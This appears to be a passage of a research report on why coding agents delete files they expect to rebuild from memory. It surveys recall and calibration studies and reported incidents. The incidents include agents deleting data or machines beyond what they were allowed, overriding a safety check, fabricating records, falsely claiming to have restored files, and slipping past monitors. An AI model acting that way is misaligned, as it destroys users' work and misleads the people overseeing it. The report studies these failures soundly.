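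Scores were lower on longer documents. After ten round trips, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Laban and colleagues also gave four models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The models scored about 6 points lower on average with the tools than without them, partly because they often wrote out whole files when they could have changed them with code.

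Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), by the same researchers, says that the benchmark was a stress test with little human oversight. It adds that commercial systems can reduce such damage with verification and specialised tools. The results are therefore better evidence of what models do when they regenerate text unchecked than of how often users lose data.

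Newer models show a similar problem on a different task. *AVCodeEdit* (2026) gave three models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, 50 tasks in which they edited audio and video through code, with one new goal in each of three rounds. By the third round, the projects failed between 8% and 12% of the preservation checks they had initially passed, even though the models had kept the code and the session history throughout.

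The tests differ in what the model had to work from:

| Source | What the model had | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The full text in context | Copying a passage | DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 97% of code passages and 56% of contract clauses exactly |
| Haque and colleagues | The full list in context | Copying numbers into code | No complete copies of 300 or 500 numbers |
| Laban and colleagues | The current document in context | Editing, then reversing the edit | GPT 5.4 scored 94% after one round trip and 72% after ten |
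| *AVCodeEdit* | The project's code and the session history | Editing in three rounds | 88–92% of initially passed preservation checks still held |
| *Extracting books from production language models* | The opening of a book | Reproducing the rest from the weights | Two whole books almost word for word, but output often diverged early |

Only the test with books measured reproduction from memory, and it used famous texts that are likely to appear many times in training data. None of the five tests measured how accurately an agent rewrites a private file after compaction has removed the text from its context. Such an agent has less to work from than the models that copied or edited text, so it would probably be less accurate on any line it could not derive from elsewhere.

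### Why the rebuilt file looks right

A model writes remembered and invented lines by the same process, choosing one likely token after another. An invented line is therefore as fluent as a remembered one, and a reader cannot tell them apart by how they read. Invented lines also tend to fit the project, because the model can copy naming habits, indentation and comment style from other files in its context window.

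Automatic checks mostly test whether code is well formed. The harness that Fan and colleagues built checks each Python file after an edit for problems such as syntax errors, undefined names and unused imports. These checks would not catch a wrong timeout. Haque and colleagues warn that code with missing or altered numbers can also run without an error and pass superficial tests, because they test what the code does, not whether its embedded data is intact.

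Tests catch some bad rewrites. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Codex CLI rewrote existing code in 20 runs. The researchers then restored the project's original tests, which failed in 17 of those runs. In one, the agent had replaced a named set of options with plain text values, so the tests could no longer import the original. Changes like this are easy to detect because other code depends on the missing name.

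A changed rule is harder to catch. Suppose a deleted function split a bill between customers and charged any leftover cent to the first one, while the rebuilt version drops it. Both versions pass a test that splits €10 between two people. Only a test that leaves a cent over, such as €10 split between three, would reveal the difference, and the developer may never have written one.

A reviewer of the change faces the same difficulty. Reviewers usually compare the old and new versions, but Git can't show the old version of a file it never stored. If they open the new configuration file, they will see a timeout of 30 seconds, which is what they would expect.

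## How well models judge their own recall

A reader cannot tell whether a model remembered a line or invented it, but the model might have better information. An agent with a poor memory would still be fairly safe if it could judge which parts of a file it knew, because it would copy the file whenever it expected to recall it poorly. No published study has measured this judgement for files. Researchers have measured how well models judge their answers to factual questions, what models do when material is missing, and how well agents predict whether they will complete a task.

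### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. A researcher sorts the model's answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that an answer is right and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better on both measures.

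Suppose three agents each rebuild ten files and get six right. Before each rebuild, they state how likely they are to succeed:

| Agent | Stated probabilities and results | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for five files (three right), 60% for five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| B | 60% for all ten files (six right) | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 90% for six files (all right), 10% for four (none right) | 0.10 | 0.01 |

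Agent A is 30 points too confident about half its files and exactly right about the other half, so its ECE is 0.15. Agent B is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help identify which four files it will get wrong. Agent C's estimates are ten points off in both groups, but they perfectly separate the good rebuilds from the bad ones. That separation improves the Brier score but doesn't affect ECE.

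Researchers also report separation on its own as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Agent C scores 1, while agents A and B both score 0.5, which is no better than chance.

All three agents should copy every file, because none of them ever gives a probability near the 0.998 threshold from the configuration file example. Whether deletion is safe depends on how often an agent is right when it gives a probability close to 1, and an average over all its answers may not show this.

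### Factual questions

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and co-authors at Anthropic tested whether language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, which worked better when a model was first shown several of its own attempts. They then trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the estimates were less well calibrated.

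P(IK) also rose when the researchers put a relevant source text in the prompt. An agent about to delete a file needs a similar ability to tell whether the file's text is still in its context window. But the experiment tested whether a document would help to answer a question. A compaction summary that is relevant to the file might also raise the agent's confidence without containing any of the lines it needs.

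In later benchmarks, models no longer state a probability but can decline to answer. SimpleQA Verified, Google's variant of an OpenAI benchmark, consists of short factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers 42 topics. Models take these tests without search tools. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, so declining leaves the score unchanged and a wrong answer cancels out a right one.

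When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, only three frontier models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Grok 4 gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 64% of the questions it did not get right, and GPT-5 did so on 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave about as many wrong answers as right ones, while GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers than right ones per hundred questions.

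Newer models do much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 had a net score (correct minus incorrect answers) of 0.57 on the public part of AA-Omniscience. Since correct and incorrect answers cannot add up to more than 100%, it answered at most 21.5% of the questions wrongly. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored slightly higher, within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

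A higher net score can mean that a model knows more or that it is better at recognising what it doesn't know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separates these explanations on four benchmarks, including SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5 had a much higher net score than Claude Opus 4.8 on all four because it got more questions right. Opus 4.8 had made its gains mainly by declining to answer when it was uncertain. On three of the four benchmarks, it gave the fewest wrong answers of the Claude models compared. Declining when uncertain matters more than wider knowledge when a model tries to recall the custom lines of a private file.

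The penalty for wrong answers in these benchmarks is also mild. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one point, a model with probability p of being right expects to score p − (1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 50%. A model that maximized its expected score would therefore answer at 51% confidence. That level of confidence is reasonable for a quiz but far too low for an agent deciding whether to delete the only copy of a file.

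### When the material is missing

Two of Anthropic's tests, each with 500 prompts, are closer to the case of an agent that no longer has a file in its context. They measure what a model does when it lacks something it needs to respond properly.

In the missing-reference test, the prompt refers to something that is not there, such as a file the user forgot to attach, an unfilled slot in a template or an earlier conversation that never took place. The honest response is to ask for what is missing. In the unavailable-tool test, the prompt asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool to do so. The model fails if it makes up the output and leads the user to believe that it ran a tool.

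Anthropic reports how often each model avoided inventing anything. Subtracting those figures from 100 gives the failure rates:

| Model | Invented the missing reference | Invented tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 18% | 13% |

Mythos 5 invented missing references twice as often as Opus 4.8 and three times as often as Mythos Preview. With 500 prompts, chance is very unlikely to explain either difference, though it could explain the gap between Opus 4.8 (9%) and Mythos Preview (6%). The models rank differently on the two tests, so a model that is good at noticing a missing attachment won't necessarily notice a missing tool. Anthropic links Mythos 5's result to its factual recall, saying the model is more inclined to attempt an answer, which helps when it knows the answer but hurts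 when the material is absent.

Another test in the same system card had a very different result. Anthropic asked models for the exact command for running a command-line tool that did not appear in their training data, with no way to look it up. In every case, Mythos 5 responded that it did not have the answer. The test resembles rebuilding a deleted private file, because both require exact text that the model does not have.

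The wording of the request may explain the difference. A question about an unfamiliar tool invites the model to consider whether it knows the answer, while a prompt that mentions "the attached report" assumes a report is attached, and a model that accepts this has to make up the contents. Anthropic tests this more directly with false premises, asking both whether something exists and how people usually apply it. A model can reject the premise when asked directly but accept it when the user presupposes it.

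A compacted session resembles the missing attachment more than the unfamiliar tool. The summary records that the agent read the configuration file and found a fault near line 210, so the agent has good reason to think it knows the file. It might therefore invent contents more than 18% of the time, because it did read the file once. It might also do so much less often, because an agent usually has a working tool for reading files, although that tool can't help once the agent has deleted the file.

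Anthropic reports a different measurement for Mythos 5.1, from an automated audit that ran about 4,100 investigations per model. The audit scored conversations for, among other things, "input hallucination", which includes misrepresenting the contents of files and the output of tools. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than earlier models. The audit scores rate or severity on a ten-point scale, so it doesn't show how far the 18% has fallen. But because the definition includes files, the improvement suggests that the result for Mythos 5 is not a fixed property of more capable models.

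### Agents that predict their own success

An agent that says "a clean start will be quicker" is predicting how its own work will go. In several studies, researchers asked agents to state such predictions as probabilities and compared them with the results.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. They tested models without hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could solve the task while producing its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most models' estimates still predicted success on individual tasks better than chance, but only the Claude models showed a trend of improvement in this from one version to the next.

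*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found the same overconfidence in longer command-line tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a project. It tested three open-weight models on two benchmarks, and each model forecast its performance from the task description alone. All three were too confident on both benchmarks, though the large model, GLM-5.2, was the least so.

Models that forecast the same chance of success can perform very differently. On one task, which involved a web service with login tokens, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both put their chance of success at 88%. In 32 attempts, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B failed every time.

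On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, and the two small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. The small models would have done better by answering 50% every time, which would have scored no worse than 0.25. GLM-5.2 would also have done slightly better by giving its true average success rate, 73%, for every task, although it could not have known that figure beforehand.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) adapted P(IK) to agents as P(IS), for "I succeed". The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming jobs that require changes to several files. One session of a model did the work, and another session of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after it. The estimating session could read the project but not run code.

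| Study | Model | When it made the forecast | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suvarna and colleagues, easier benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Before | about 86% | 73% |
| | Tmax-9B | Before | about 77% | 55% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | Before | about 80% | 42% |
| Suvarna and colleagues, harder benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Before | about 77% | 62% |
| | Tmax-9B | Before | about 56% | 32% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | Before | about 63% | 22% |
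| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | After | 73% | 35% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | After | 77% | 22% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | After | 61% | 27% |

Kaddour and colleagues found that models' errors in estimating their chances of success leaned toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary with the difficulty of the task.

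Seeing the finished work did not help the agents tell success from failure. AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the work and between 0.51 and 0.58 after it. The drop for any one model could be chance, but AUROC fell for all three. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the work, the forecasting agent gave a 45% chance of success. The biggest risk it listed was that the job required the exact name of an internal setting, with no reference to look it up in. After seeing a finished change that looked sensible, the reviewing agent gave an 82% chance, but the change failed.

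The forecasting agent had recognized that the task needed an exact string that the model might not have, which is also the problem with rebuilding a configuration file. It lost that doubt once it saw plausible text, although the text added no evidence that the string was right. An agent that deletes a file and reads over its own replacement could lose its doubt in the same way.

Doubt that arises during the work is no more reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident as the work went on in 97% of its runs, and GPT-5.2-Codex in 71%, but their confidence fell by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it did so by lowering all the estimates by a similar amount. Rescaling that model's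 ordinary estimates against known results gave an ECE of 0.01, but still would not have shown which changes were wrong.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found more encouraging results for agents that carry out tasks in a physical or simulated space. All eight models estimated their task completion more accurately after the work than before it. They still generally overestimated it, and their confidence rose along with their accuracy, so ECE for their final judgements remained between 9.2% and 35.4%. These agents could observe some of the effects of their actions, which may be why hindsight helped them more than it helped agents reading code they could not run. An agent that has deleted a file and has no copy can check whether the service starts, but not what the file contained.

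### Two accounts of overconfidence

In 2025, Adam Kalai and co-authors at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that models guess because the usual tests reward guessing. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure gains, on average, a tenth of a point by answering and nothing by declining. Developers who select models by these scores will tend to favor ones that guess.

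They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above t, which is the same rule as the one for deciding whether to delete. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50%, as in AA-Omniscience, and nine points at 90%. For the configuration file, where the threshold was 1 − 1/480, the penalty would be 479 points.

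The argument also has a statistical part, about what models learn before anyone grades them. A model cannot work out facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, Kalai and co-authors expect a model that always answers to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The supplier's 95-second timeout is just as arbitrary and does not appear in the training data at all.

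Some evidence suggests that later training makes models worse at judging how likely they are to be right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before the training that turned it into an assistant, and less so afterwards. This explanation also fits coding agents well, because if the reward depends on whether the final tests pass, an agent that stops to ask for a backup scores no better than one that fails.

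But a reward for guessing explains only why a model answers when it is unsure, not why it would believe it is sure. A student who fills in every box on a multiple-choice exam may know which answers are guesses. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for a probability, which the agents gained nothing by inflating, yet their estimates were off by 34 to 55 points after they reviewed the work. Perhaps the confident manner that training rewards in answers also affects the probabilities models state, but this is an extra assumption. Encouraging models to abstain has not solved the problem so far either. Anthropic trains Claude to decline when it isn't confident and publishes scores that penalise wrong answers, but Mythos 5 still did worse than its predecessors on missing references.

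The other account comes from a 2024 study of Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. Javier Ferrando and co-authors found internal features that respond to whether the model recognises a name, such as that of a film or a sports player. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about people who did not exist, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline to answer questions about famous people.

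In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their account, the model declines to answer by default, but a signal that responds to familiar names switches this refusal off. The signal can fire even when the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write.

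An agent could make the same mistake with a file. After an hour of work, the file's name has appeared in the context dozens of times, along with its section headings and the errors it caused. If this familiarity suppresses doubt, the agent would be confident that it remembers the whole file when it remembers only a few lines exactly. A file with a standard name might be riskier still, because that name appeared thousands of times in the model's training data.

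That is an extrapolation from questions about public figures, and nobody has reported looking for such a signal in an agent that is about to delete something. The Anthropic researchers traced the mechanism through a simplified stand-in for the model, and they reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Recognition is also usually a sensible cue, since models do know more about names they have seen often. It doesn't easily explain forecasts of success on a new programming task, where there is no name to recognise.

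The accounts are compatible but make different predictions about files. Training that rewards guessing could make a model rely on a weak sign of knowledge, and that sign could be a false sense of familiarity. If grading is the main cause, heavier penalties for wrong answers should reduce the number of unjustified rebuilds. If familiarity is the main cause, an agent's confidence that it can rebuild a file should rise with the number of times a session mentions the file, even when the amount of surviving text stays the same.

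### From facts and tasks to files

Tests of calibration on facts or task success don't measure how well an agent judges whether it can reproduce a particular file. An agent could do well on AA-Omniscience and still misjudge how much of a configuration file it remembers. It could also be bad at forecasting its coding success but know exactly which files are in its context window.

Models probably overestimate their ability to rebuild files, since they overestimated themselves on short Python tasks, long command-line sessions, large code changes and physical tasks. Plausible text probably misleads them here too, because a rebuilt file looks at least as convincing as a mistaken code change.

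The size of the error may not carry over to rebuilding files. Most of the largest gaps in the table come from hard tasks, where the models succeeded only 22% to 42% of the time and so had plenty of room to overestimate. Suvarna and colleagues found that overconfidence grew by two or three points when the same models moved to the harder benchmark. Copying a short file that is still in the context window is much easier, so the gap there could be small. Compaction makes the task far harder, and the agent may not lower its estimate to match its real chances.

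Calibration can also vary by subject. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 in a biology exercise from November 2026. Anthropic judged the model highly capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". Researchers would have to test separately how well a model judges its recall of files.

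Such a test could mislead if it scored each line separately. The model in the earlier example knew every standard line but had only an even chance of getting each of the three custom settings right. It could state 99.6% confidence in every line and still have almost no calibration error per line. It would be more useful to know whether the model's confidence drops on those three lines, but that is separation, which ECE does not measure.

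The definition of success also matters. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) asks an agent to state, at each step, the probability that the whole task will succeed, because many different steps can lead to a good outcome. This makes sense for most work, but in the constructed example the task was to start the service, and the service did start. An agent trained to predict that outcome, for instance with rewards for calibration, would learn that its confidence in deleting the file was justified.

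A high threshold is also hard to test. To be 95% sure that an agent's rebuilds fail less than once in 480 attempts, a researcher would need about 1,440 successful rebuilds in a row. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks, which is enough to show that a model predicting 77% success succeeds 22% of the time, but far too few to tell whether a model predicting 99.9% success succeeds 99.9% of the time or only 99%. In the example, that difference decides whether the agent can skip the copy.

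## Reported incidents and what each one shows

Users have published hundreds of accounts of agents destroying their files, and in a few, the agent then wrote the contents again. None establishes all four conditions of the failure: that the agent destroyed data, expected to recreate it, relied on memory to do so, and had a worse memory of it than it assumed. In the closest cases, an agent overwrote a long file after reading only part of it. In most of the well-known incidents, the agent was wrong about something else, such as where a file was or which machine it was allowed to delete.

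### Files rewritten from the chat

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In *Deleted unrelated files during refactoring*, a bug report about a July 2025 version, a user describes losing files twice in one day while the agent was refactoring a project (reorganising code without changing what it does). Five files disappeared the first time and one the second. The agent noticed their names in a list of deleted files in its context and offered to recreate the missing one. According to the user, the agent could recreate all the files from the chat history but could not restore them from a checkpoint, one of Cursor's snapshots.

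This case clearly meets only the third condition, and only after the loss. Nobody established what had deleted the files. The user normally had to confirm every deletion by hand. The user had also removed an empty folder while the agent was working, which may have been related. The agent offered to recreate a file after it was already gone, so the offer isn't evidence of a plan to delete and rebuild.

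The user doesn't mention comparing the new files with the old ones. The agent proposed to recreate one file "with the proper settings-based configuration", so it may have been writing an improved version instead of a copy. That file had also been among the first five, so the version that disappeared the second time was probably already a rebuild.

In other reports, the agent deleted the file first and then wrote the new one. *Please create a new file first, then delete the old one*, from October 2025, is a complaint that Cursor sometimes does this when asked to rebuild a document. The user points out that if anything goes wrong between the two steps, both versions are lost. The agent very probably expected to recreate the document, since that was the request. But the user doesn't report any missing content, and an agent that has just read a short document may well have all of it in its context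 window.

In *Delete & re-creation of file cause duplicated data*, a user running GPT-5.4 in a March 2026 version of Cursor found duplicated data after the agent deleted a file and recreated it. Cursor's staff suspected that the editor had kept the old contents in memory while the agent was writing the new ones, which would make this a fault in the editor rather than in the agent's recall.

### The catalogue of 290 reports

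The largest collection of cases comes from a study of file misuse by Zhong and colleagues, who gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define their labels, had an agent label all 290, then reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

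Only 158 of the reports are incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw without demonstrated harm. The model contributed to the problem in 168 reports, the harness in 218, and the user's review of proposed actions in 105. Many reports fall into more than one of these groups. In 76 reports, the model pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files when the user had asked it to archive them. In 50 reports, it went beyond the scope of the task.

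In 68% of the incidents and attacks where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it made false claims, such as inventing recovery steps. The researchers call these claims lies, but an agent that has lost track of what it did could make the same claims by confabulating, and public reports rarely include enough of the session to tell which happened.

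The catalogue gives each report a one-line description, and about a dozen of these resemble rebuilding from memory. The closest involve Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent:

- It overwrote large files with the fragments it had read, then lost more by running `git checkout` to recover.
- It replaced a project's log in full, destroying the history, in a case that the catalogue attributes to context compression.
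- It failed to replace a short passage in a file, so it rewrote the whole file, with some of the content wrong or missing.

In all three cases, the agent used a tool that writes a complete file. Even a small change with this tool requires the agent to supply every other line, which makes sense only if it expects to reproduce them. The second condition is therefore likely to hold even without a statement from the agent. With the large files, the agent had seen only fragments, so the third and fourth conditions probably hold too. This is the nearest match in the public record to the failure described here.

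The agent may instead have thought that the tool would add its text to the file and leave the rest alone, or that some program would fill in the missing lines. In another report, Gemini CLI replaced unchanged code with "(rest of methods ...)", which marked the real code for deletion. An agent that writes such a placeholder isn't trying to recall the code.

The new file's contents can help distinguish these explanations. *Silent Corruption*, a post on the timetobuildbob blog, which an autonomous agent writes, describes a session in April 2026 that should have added a test result to a 248-line list of ideas. The session instead replaced the entire list with one bullet point, and Git recorded 248 deletions and one insertion. If the agent had expected to reproduce the list, it would presumably have written out some version of it. The single new line suggests the agent thought it was adding to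 the file, so this case probably does not meet the second condition.

One Codex report follows much the same sequence as the constructed example of the configuration file. On Windows, Codex's patches failed to apply, and it deleted files and recreated them. But the damage was to emojis and other special characters, which Codex had saved in the wrong encoding. A model could corrupt characters this way even if it remembered every one correctly.

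In other reports, agents misrepresented the recovery after deleting files. Codex deleted uncommitted files twice and then falsely claimed to have restored them from Git. Claude Code deleted all of a user's unstaged files, brought back old versions as a supposed recovery, and then deleted everything again. The descriptions don't show that either agent was counting on a recovery when it deleted the files.

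In another case, Claude Code deleted the output of an 11-hour computation and restarted the job while the user slept. The agent may have been right that the job could produce the output again. If so, a program would regenerate the data, and the agent would not have to recreate it from memory, but the user still lost 11 hours.

An agent can also overestimate a replacement it has already written. Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* describes a Codex bug report from April 2026 about an agent that was rewriting a project from Python to Go. The agent judged the new version "complete enough" and deleted the project. A second model, which reviews risky commands in place of a person, approved the deletion. The agent was too confident in its rebuild, as the fourth condition requires. But it still had the original on disk before the deletion, so it could have run both versions and compared the results.

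### Copies that were not there

In some cases, the agent made a copy before it deleted anything, but the copy was useless. buildersitch's *How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes an agent that created a backup branch, a second line of history in the same Git repository, before removing some files from the project's history. It then overrode a safety check and ran a command that rewrote every branch, including the backup. The command also deleted the old commits, so Git could no longer restore them.

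The developer realised that the code might still exist in Claude Code's session log, which recorded the text of each file the agent had read or written. Recovering code from this log counts as restoring it, even though the stored copy is part of a conversation log. A Codex user in the catalogue recovered 3,000 lines by hand from the conversation history.

Zhong and colleagues list a more damaging case involving Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork copied a folder that it was about to delete, but some of the files were empty placeholders for documents stored in iCloud, Apple's online storage. It then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. A copy protects a file only if it includes the file's contents. Cowork could have found the problem by checking the size of the copied files.

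All of these agents could have believed they had a sound backup. That belief is about storage, so the cases don't meet the third condition.

### Kiro's plan to delete and recreate

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon Web Services customers use to track their spending, was down for 13 hours in one region. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is everything a service needs to run, such as its servers, settings and permissions.

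Amazon replied that the cause was misconfigured access, which gave the engineer broader permissions than intended. It said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action.

The reported decision is the clearest public evidence of the second condition, because the decision to delete the environment included a plan to recreate it. But it doesn't show that Kiro planned to rely on memory. Cloud engineers often keep a written definition of an environment that a program can use to rebuild it. If Kiro planned to use one, it was relying on a stored copy, and the incident doesn't meet the third condition.

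Settings missing from the new environment could have caused the long outage, but so could an accurate rebuild that was slow. Neither Amazon nor the *Financial Times* has published a comparison of the old and new environments, so there is no public evidence of confabulated recall.

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true. Kiro was able to delete the environment because it had excessive permissions, and the reported plan would explain why it did so. Narrower permissions would have kept the plan from doing harm, but the plan might have been just as mistaken.

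### Agents that were wrong about something else

In July 2025, a user asked Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. The user concluded that each file had taken the same new name and overwritten the one before it, leaving only the last. The agent expected to find the files at their destination, so it had no reason to plan to rebuild them. Listing the contents of the parent folder would have shown that the new folder didn't exist.

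The same month, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts applications. The agent deleted the application's live database although Lemkin had told it to make no changes. It also fabricated records and told him that he could not recover the deleted data, but he later restored it with Replit's rollback feature.

Replit's agent fabricated records, but Lemkin's account doesn't show that it deleted the database because it expected to write the records again. The agent also made the opposite mistake from the one this report covers, because it was too pessimistic about getting the data back.

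In April 2026, an agent running in Cursor deleted a storage volume that held the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had been working on a problem in the staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing, and assumed that the volume belonged only to staging. There is no public evidence that the agent expected the volume could be recreated, though it might have, since developers often treat test data as replaceable.

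A mistake in a single command can also destroy many files. *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files* describes an agent in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, that tried to edit a batch of files with one line of Python. The command opened each file for writing, which emptied it, before reading the old text. It damaged about 54 files and removed roughly 6,000 lines. The user restored the project from Git but lost the uncommitted work. The agent had meant the program to read the files' contents from disk, so it wasn't relying on its own memory of them.

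Many other reports involve Git commands that discard uncommitted work. *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, by yurukusa, reports three between 25 April and 8 May 2026. An agent might run such a command because it believes that there are no uncommitted changes, that the changes are worthless, or that it can write them again. We can't tell from the command alone which of these the agent believed, if any.

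### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an incident inside the company. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3 (simulated computers that run on shared hardware). The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It ended active processes and forcibly removed worktrees, the extra working folders attached to a Git repository. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

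The published account is a summary written by OpenAI's monitoring system, and it doesn't mention any plan to recreate the machines or the work on them. The model may have thought that these were the machines the user meant, or that it had permission to delete similar ones. Uncommitted work may have been lost, as can happen when an agent wrongly believes it can rebuild what it deletes, but there is no sign that the model relied on its memory of the contents.

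After the public release in July 2026, developers reported losing their own data. Vaughan lists several cases, including that of Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company, who lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode, which lets the agent run directly on the user's computer.

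OpenAI found "a handful" of such cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said they occurred most often when Codex was running with full access and no sandbox, a barrier that restricts which files a program can change. The model tried to make `$HOME`, which normally stands for the user's home directory, refer to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The error was about which directory would be deleted, as in the deletion of the directory "~" described earlier.

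OpenAI also estimated how often the model misbehaves. It had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue the same partial coding sessions, taken from inside the company, while another model simulated the tool responses. A monitor then classified the final turn of each session by type of misbehaviour and by severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval.

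According to OpenAI, Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though the absolute rates were low. Vaughan, citing the card, puts the rate of destructive actions at 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5, or about one turn in 5,300 compared with one in 33,000. Sol's rate is roughly six times GPT-5.5's, but because the figures are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about five to eight. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, reads a rate of 0.25% from OpenAI's chart, but that figure is for getting around restrictions, a different category.

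Vaughan argues that a user who triggers thousands of agent actions a day will almost inevitably see a destructive one within a working week. But OpenAI classified turns rather than individual actions, and a single turn can include hundreds of actions. At the reported rate, the chance of at least one destructive turn over five days would be about 61% for a user who ran 1,000 turns a day and about 2% for a user who ran 20.

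Those calculations also assume that OpenAI's estimate applies to other users, which may not be true. OpenAI's staff often use the highest reasoning settings, and OpenAI suspects that these make the model more persistent. The simulation was fairly realistic but not perfect. When a model was given a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time. OpenAI saw increases of similar size in its real internal traffic, which supports the comparison between the models more than the exact rates.

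None of these rates measures how often an agent deletes data that it wrongly expects to rebuild. The monitor looked for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning, and Mowshowitz objects that this could miss models that don't realise what they are doing. An agent that believed it could rebuild a file might describe the deletion as routine, so the monitor might not flag it.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

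After the PocketOS deletion, the company's founder asked the agent to explain what it had done. Its answer included "I guessed instead of verifying". This fits the known facts and may be correct, but when the agent wrote it, its context already included a record of the deletion, a question that assumed it was at fault, and the rules it had broken. Another session of the same model that had taken no part in the deletion could probably have written a similar confession from the same material.

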